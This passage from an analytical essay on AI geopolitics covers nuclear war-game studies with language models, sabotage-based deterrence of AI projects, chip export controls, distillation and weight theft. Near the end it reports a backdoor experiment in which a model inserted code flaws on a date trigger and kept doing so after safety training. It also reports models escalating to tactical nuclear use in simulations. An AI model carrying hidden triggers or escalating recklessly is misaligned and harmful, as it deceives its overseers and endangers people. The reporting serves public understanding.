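Unfounded fear can also do damage. Rendall and colleagues accept that Fearon may be right about countermeasures, but warn that worries about a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Suppose a government expects 100 units of damage if its rival strikes first and 90 if it strikes first, because most of the rival's weapons would survive. Striking first reduces its expected damage only if it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If its generals believe that AI-guided targeting would cut the damage to 30, the threshold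 falls to 30 percent, whether or not they are right. Fearon agrees that mutual fear of this kind in a crisis is more likely than a planned attack outside one.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games, some with a deadline. The models chose their moves from a numbered ladder of escalation. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) at 450 and threats of strategic attack at 850, while 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. Accidents in the simulation could also push a player higher up the ladder.

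In the paper, the 95 percent figure that made headlines is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. Actual use was less common, but not rare. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games and made strategic threats in 64 percent, but never started an all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through a simulated accident. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

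Each model played about 14 games, so Claude's 86 percent means 12 games out of 14. With so few games, its underlying rate could plausibly be between 57 and 98 percent. The models were also playing fictional leaders with nothing real at stake. The experiment is better evidence that models readily escalate in such games than of how often they would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer, who writes about military technology, repeated the popular reading of the result, that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". He argues that people drew the wrong lesson from it. The danger in the simulation arises only if a leader hands the decision to a machine or follows its advice against their own judgement, and he thinks political leaders are far too confident in themselves to do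 either. Authoritarian leaders, in his view, are the least likely to share the power to launch. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He adds that armies want AI to find moving targets, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

Singer is probably right about launch orders in Washington and Beijing, but his argument is weaker when he extends it to every government. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority down the ranks if an attack cuts off the leadership. In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Rendall and colleagues suspect that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind their rivals.

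A leader can also keep the final decision and still depend on AI for the facts. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that commanders under pressure may receive a list of options from an algorithm and trust it over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. A pledge to keep humans in control of launches would not prevent this. Singer himself worries about bad information and haste. Leaders have had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and respond. He expects manoeuvring hypersonic missiles to leave them less than ten, because sensors detect these missiles later.

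### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The threat of retaliation can deter a rival from using a weapon, but it does little to stop the rival from developing one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to deter development, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but a state following MAIM threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to destroy the rival's cities afterwards.

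Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the winner-takes-all argument but conclude from it that rivals have a reason to stop a superintelligence project, whether they expect the project to succeed or its makers to lose control of the AI.

The main trigger is what the three call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. AI that helps human researchers, as it does today, would not count. A state that detected a recursion would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the project, then physically strike data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down.

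In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another in any case, and propose ways to make this temptation less dangerous (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). Governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, discuss which projects they consider intolerable and eventually allow inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival might see it as a drastic escalation. The superpowers deliberately left themselves vulnerable in a similar way in 1972, when they agreed to strict limits on missile defences.

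### Does MAIM meet the conditions for deterrence?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis tests the proposal against a checklist of conditions from deterrence theory. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that warns about superintelligence.) His main complaint is that a red line is hard to draw because AI takes over research gradually, whereas in the nuclear case an invasion or a missile launch is a fairly distinct event. A developer can automate a little more each month without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Once automation is complete, there may be very little time left to respond.

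Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, and that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining what would qualify, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, because a rival might hold back for other reasons. Chinese hackers have spent years gaining access to American infrastructure and may be saving that access for a war.

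A red line can be vague, but a rival still has to notice when somebody crosses it. The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 after its aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute points out that a similar signal is unlikely for superintelligence. METR's evaluators could estimate Anthropic's pace only roughly, even from inside the company, and a foreign government would have to decide whether to order a bombing with far less access.

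Inspections would help, and the proponents think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a credible threat to obtain the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spying is enough to begin with, because security at most AI companies is lax. That may be true now, but the companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their security.

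It is unclear how well sabotage would work. If a training run is disrupted, the developer can restart from the last saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz. Abecassis reports that in the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, stress that today's data centres are huge, hot and very hard to put underground, and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Both views could be right, since destroying a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising, but they also expect it to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. They warn that if developers learned to resist cyber attacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

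*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) raises a more basic problem. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its project, just as it would if it carried on and the sabotage succeeded, so the threat alone gives it little reason to give in. Suppose winning is worth 100 points and a failed attempt costs 5. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, carrying on is worth 5.5 points on average, while giving up is worth nothing. With these numbers, the threat deters only if sabotage succeeds more than about 95 percent of the time, or if the saboteur also threatens something else the state values. Adding wider threats makes MAIM a strategy of punishment, with more of the escalation risks that its gradual ladder is supposed to reduce.

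Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less risky research methods, and would reveal its belligerent intentions by fortifying its laboratories. The last point is hard to accept, because a developer that wants to keep criminals from stealing its models would also fortify its laboratories. A state that took fortification as proof of hostility would be caught in the security dilemma.

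Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that made MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because it relies on preventing a rival's AI project from succeeding, and the threat of sabotage can deter a developer without the developer knowing who would carry it out.

This is a fair description of the strategy, but it also shows why MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait during a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate later, whereas a state that relies on sabotage may find its threat worthless if the rival finishes the project or learns to protect it. MAIM therefore rewards acting early, on poor evidence, an incentive the nuclear powers spent decades trying to remove. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that any race to superintelligence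 would create this pressure, with or without their plan. The criticism weakens their claim that the result would be stable more than it weakens their case for discussing red lines in advance.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can observe both. However, countries would then also lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. Others at RAND prefer resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience is closer to the logic of second-strike forces, and it looks better than deliberate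 vulnerability for deterring an attack. But it would also make it harder for outsiders to stop a project that was going dangerously wrong.

### Preventive attack and Taiwan

A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before it becomes more dangerous. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and both Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it, even though China had no means of striking the United States.

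The two leading countries in AI can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, particularly while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. But Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

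In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller emphasises that such decisions depend more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can actually do. Chinese leaders who expected to copy American models and put them to use more quickly would have little reason to attack the laboratories developing them. A country with a weak AI industry and no hope of copying the leader might be more desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as an example.

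Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time may be the long period of uncertainty before anyone has AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument depends heavily on transparency, but governments and companies tend to become more secretive when they think they are racing.

Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be hard to disguise and could start a major war. Limited sabotage is much more likely, and harder to deter. The victim may not know who did it, and nobody would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a corrupted training run. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not work either because, as Mueller and his RAND colleagues point out, a state that is losing the race might gladly accept that damage if its opponent's industry suffered more.

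The most likely setting for a larger attack is Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American developers use. A Chinese blockade could slow American AI development without an attack on American territory. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so a blockade would not stop a project that was about to succeed. It would be more tempting to a government that thought it had a few years before its rival pulled far ahead.

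China claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, so an AI race would add a motive, and perhaps a deadline, to a dispute that could already lead to war. In a war, either side might attack the other's data centres simply to weaken its economy or armed forces. New chip factories in the United States would make a blockade of Taiwan less damaging to American AI, but they would also give Washington one less reason to defend the island.

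## Chips and computing power as a means of holding a rival back

A government that will not risk bombing a rival's data centres can still refuse to sell it the chips they need. The United States and Britain tried something similar with uranium in 1944, when they set up a joint trust to buy as much of the world's supply as they could. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought a Soviet bomb might take as long as 20 years, partly because he believed the Soviet Union had hardly any good ore, but it took only four. Soviet troops seized German stocks of uranium oxide, which Soviet physicists estimated saved them about a year, and miners extracted more uranium in Saxony, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia.

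### Uranium and chips compared

Raw uranium turned out to be too common to control, but weapons material is much scarcer. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and raising that share to around 90 percent takes an enrichment plant. Making plutonium takes a reactor, and extracting it takes a chemical plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a bomb. Inspectors can ask about every missing kilogram because both materials are radioactive, laboratories can often work out where a sample came from, and there are few civilian buyers.

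Nobody could do that with AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will make roughly 6 million of them in 2026, and a bank or a film studio has as good a reason to buy them as a weapons laboratory does. A chip also gives off nothing that a border guard could detect. But a smuggler gains very little from one chip, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Chip controls can therefore work even if some chips get through, as long as the number is small compared with what the leading country has.

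Chips also go out of date, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. A country that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind within a year or two, but it can close much of the gap in a single year of lax enforcement.

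### Where the supply chain is narrow

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, knows how to build. Inside each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, and the tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength makes it possible to print very small features. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory.

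ASML has never been allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, uses an older type and has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the 2022 H100. Huawei will also make only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, so its total output of computing power will be roughly 25 times smaller. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but not before 2030, and Nvidia may do the same in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind for the rest of the decade.

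China also controls some bottlenecks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points to China's hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, which American manufacturers of robots and vehicles can't easily buy elsewhere. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths. Weeks later it suspended them under a truce in which Washington also suspended a new export rule. A uranium embargo never exposed the United States to such retaliation, because the Soviet Union supplied so little that American industry needed.

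### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The limits on chips applied only to those that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model that made it famous.

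A year later BIS closed that gap with a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and began judging chips by their "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's calculating speed but plenty of memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them. In December 2024 the Biden administration also restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies and other organisations to its blacklist, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes.

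Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. The following month BIS' *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that such licences would be refused with case-by-case review. Congress was meanwhile considering tighter limits on cloud computing, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this combination mixed signals.

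Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter. But on 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt included the H200, which the American government still allowed Nvidia to sell to China with a licence. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had also left Chinese data centres out of its revenue forecast.

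The day before Kress spoke, BIS had issued a rule on renting chips. For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import, because American law restricted shipping hardware but not using it remotely. BIS guidance (2026) from May had already stressed that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. The new rule covers the data centres that serve them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give such companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. Those already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

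The rule, in force since 19 November, also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those going to American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including an export category for model weights. Oddly, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict one suspect company, and that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. On the day the rule came out, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

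### The gap in computing power

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size by measuring the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs and calculating from it how much electrical power the buildings could use. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with chips it had sold about four months before the building opened. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Their 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

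The gap in national totals is smaller, partly because China has bought many foreign chips. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage a little higher, at 9 to 1.

| What is compared | American advantage |
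|---|---|
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| Total AI computing power, Parrack's estimate | 9 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 to 1 |

The last row matters most for the future because, if China had to rely on Huawei alone, the national gap would move towards the gap in that row as older chips became less important.

Export controls don't explain the whole gap in computing power, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

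### The gap between models

America's lead in models is much shorter than its lead in chips. In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. In the newest estimate, published on 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

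*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3 percent, the smallest on record. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates, because if the best model gets 97 percent of the answers on a test right and its rival gets 94, the rival makes twice as many mistakes and may well need many months to catch up. Months are the better unit for judging a race, but they also have a flaw, as the way Chinese developers have stayed so close helps to show.

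### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Smuggling is the most obvious way round the controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. Court records give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some relabelled with the name of an invented company.

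The best-known current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China (Croucher, 2026, *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*).

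Renting is probably a bigger loophole, and until November much of it was legal. The Carnegie Endowment cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used around 2,300 leading chips remotely. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, that would be about three times the new limit. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gives an estimate of China's total foreign cloud capacity equal to 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, at about half an H100 each, equal roughly 750,000 H100s. If both estimates are about right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than their main supplier makes in a year. Renting is also the easiest route to close, because a cloud company can cut off a customer's access overnight, which is impossible with smuggled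 chips.

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, including any step-by-step reasoning they contain, so it needs fewer chips than training from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer were 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, at $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about half a million dollars in total, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to train.

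It is harder to say how much distillation has contributed. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two congressional committees conclude that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credited more efficient methods. The analysts are probably right, since Chinese laboratories publish original techniques that American ones have adopted. A company's count of suspicious accounts shows that someone copied its model's answers, but not how much those answers improved the copier's model.

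Measuring the gap in months is flawed because it doesn't show how much of China's progress depends on the United States. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and the use of American models. If American laboratories slowed down, the progress that comes from copying them would slow down too. A rival six months behind might then remain behind for much longer than six months, and would catch up quickly only if most of its progress were its own.

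### Stolen weights and the atomic spies

A spy who copied a model's weights would get the model itself. The obvious precedent is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. It saved no more than that because Soviet engineers still had to build a reactor and make the plutonium, which largely determined the date of the test.

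Stealing a model's weights is more like stealing a finished bomb than a blueprint, because the thief could be running the model the same day. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary fast office connection can send in a little over two hours. Parrack argues that the American lead in models is "functionally illusory" if China can steal them overnight, and that the leading laboratories are not on course to keep out state attackers.

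If China stole a model, its supply of chips would still limit what it could do, much as the supply of plutonium limited Stalin. With a ninth of the computing power, it could run about a ninth as many copies. Stealing the model would not in itself teach China how to train the next one, though people might steal that knowledge too. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential documents on the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Chip controls and security at the laboratories work best together, because securing model weights protects a lead of months and chip controls limit how many copies a rival can run even if it steals the weights.

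### Do the controls make anyone safer?

Supporters say a lead gives the leader time to be careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) imagines two futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in 2026 and holds a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the other, it does nothing and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also thinks China would be more willing to discuss safety with a rival that was well ahead.

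Anthropic has a large commercial interest here. Its Chinese competitors offer much cheaper models, and the policies it recommends would deprive them of chips and of answers to copy. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar view by considering what would happen if the United States deliberately slowed its AI research. With nine units of computing power to China's one, American developers could match a Chinese research effort of half a unit and still have 8.5 units left to run AI across the economy, 17 times what China would have left. He also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because extra experiments bring diminishing returns. A leader could therefore give up some of that speed for safety without falling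 behind.

The arithmetic shows that the United States could proceed cautiously without losing its lead, but not that its companies will do so. The nine units belong to several American companies, and one that slows down may lose customers to another long before it loses anything to China.

Critics say that the controls damage the companies they are supposed to protect and push China to replace them. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites a 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found "significant costs" for American firms making the restricted technology. Huawei could also gain the sales that Nvidia loses in China. Rhodium Group adds that the limits encouraged Chinese companies to concentrate on cheap, efficient open-weight models, which have attracted customers around the world. If Beijing reads the controls as an attempt to keep China weak permanently,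 it will also have more reason to race, as the security dilemma predicts.

Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips years before 2022, and that discovering efficient methods takes computing power. The first point is well supported, but it doesn't show that the controls added nothing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) distinguishes a single model from a whole industry. A laboratory can usually gather enough chips for one impressive training run, so a good Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed. The controls probably have more effect on how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve.

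### Evidence that would separate the two sides

If the controls mainly help Huawei, its output should be gaining on Nvidia's faster than Somala and Bye expect. So far Huawei seems to be short of manufacturing capacity, not customers. In September it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). American policy allowed Nvidia to sell H200s at the time, but the competition had not left Huawei with unsold chips. Because Huawei already sells everything it makes, a ban can't help it much, at least until it has built new factories. The assurance of a protected market might still persuade investors to pay for those factories, but the effect would take several years to show.

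The November rule and the halt in H200 shipments are a rough experiment on how losing chips affects Chinese AI models. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese lag should grow from 6–9 months towards a year or more by late 2027. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips and the lag stays the same, either efficient methods or copying matters more than Anthropic thinks. A developer that depends on copying, unlike one that relies on efficient methods, should stall when American companies hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts, and it should rarely be first to do anything new.

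The claim that a lead makes American companies more cautious is the hardest to check, and the safety case for chip controls depends on it. Checking it would mean comparing how long these companies test their models, and how often they delay releases, when Chinese rivals are close and when they are far behind. If a longer lead brings no extra testing, the safety argument fails, though the controls may still serve American power.

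## AI companies, their platforms and their governments

American chip controls protect the lead of a few private companies, but the US government owns neither the companies nor their models. This problem hardly arose with nuclear weapons. Private firms did much of the work of building the first atomic bombs, but the government was their only customer and owned everything they made.

### Contractors then, developers now

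Du Pont built and ran the reactors that produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. It charged the government its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents, partly because critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the government ownership of all weapons material and the plants that made it. The same law made information about bomb design secret as soon as it existed, no matter who came up with it.

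| | Manhattan Project contractors | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the product | The US government | The company |
| Source of money | Taxpayers | Investors and customers |
| What is secret | The whole project, until August 1945 | Training methods and, usually, weights |
| Customers | One | Businesses, governments and the public |

An AI company has to sell its models widely to pay for the next one, so it can't withhold its best models for long. It also knows what a new model can do before any government does, whereas nuclear officials never needed a company to tell them what their own weapons could do. Anthropic, for example, briefed senior American officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access.

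Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028. So far the government has tried to steer AI companies through contracts, export law and threats.

### How AI platforms compete

Companies time their releases with rivals in mind. In May 2024 OpenAI presented a new model, GPT-4o, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Being first brings attention and some customers, but the advantage rarely lasts, so companies also compete on price. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output from its reasoning model o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for its competing model, R1.

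DeepSeek also published R1's weights, which limited what anyone could charge for the model. If ten cloud companies can run the same model, customers go to the cheapest, and the price falls towards the cost of the chips and electricity. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the profit from selling access to the model, but it may make money elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, gives away many of its Qwen models and sells cloud computing. Open weights also suit companies that are short of chips, because foreign customers run the models on their own hardware. Publishing weights also hurts competitors whose profits depend on keeping a model closed.

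Open weights are therefore a sensible commercial strategy for a company that is somewhat behind, whatever its government wants. They become less attractive as the company catches up. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its strongest model of 2025, only as a service.

The cloud companies both fund AI developers and compete with them. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, although Google has its own frontier models. Microsoft did the same for OpenAI, which agreed in late 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Deals of this size give developers computing power they couldn't otherwise afford, but commit them to spending they can cover only by growing fast.

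A customer can switch from one model to another by changing a few lines of code, but adapting everything built around the model is harder. Staff have written and tested thousands of instructions that work less well with another model, the company's data may be stored in one supplier's cloud, and a bank or hospital may need new approval for the replacement. This dependence grows slowly, and customers tend to notice it only when they try to switch.

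### American packages and Chinese weights

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages. Each package combines chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government can help finance it. The idea is that a country whose ministries run on American AI will keep buying American chips rather than Huawei's. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was an early model for this approach. G42 first had to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

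Chinese open-weight models spread without any such agreement. Anyone can download one without Beijing's permission and run it without buying a Chinese chip. Researchers at MIT and the software site Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American ones. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen over Meta's Llama as the basis for a model that handles South-East Asian languages.

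The same models are popular in the United States. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using them. Companies use the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to produce better open models of its own.

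A Chinese model on an American company's own servers doesn't send data to China, and the Chinese government can't switch it off, so in that respect it is safer than a closed model from any foreign supplier. But weights can hide behaviour that testing misses. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer has done this deliberately. American government testers did report in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models did. On this evidence, a ban on Chinese models in power grids and weapons laboratories seems reasonable, but there is less reason to worry about their use in holiday rentals.

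A country that relies on a closed American model runs a different risk, which is that the US government could cut off its access, much as it cut off India's nuclear fuel. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the export rules so much that Washington stopped deliveries. France took over the supply in 1982.

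Something similar happened with AI in June 2026, but within days. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when the US government imposed export controls on both, and the company disabled them for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and called the response disproportionate. Although export controls are aimed at foreigners, Americans lost access too, presumably because an online service can't quickly establish every user's nationality. The Commerce Department allowed both models back at the start of July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*), ending what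 ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) called a "weekslong ban".

A hospital in Lyon that had built its records system on one of those models would have had no say in the matter. Europeans already feared this. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court itself, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

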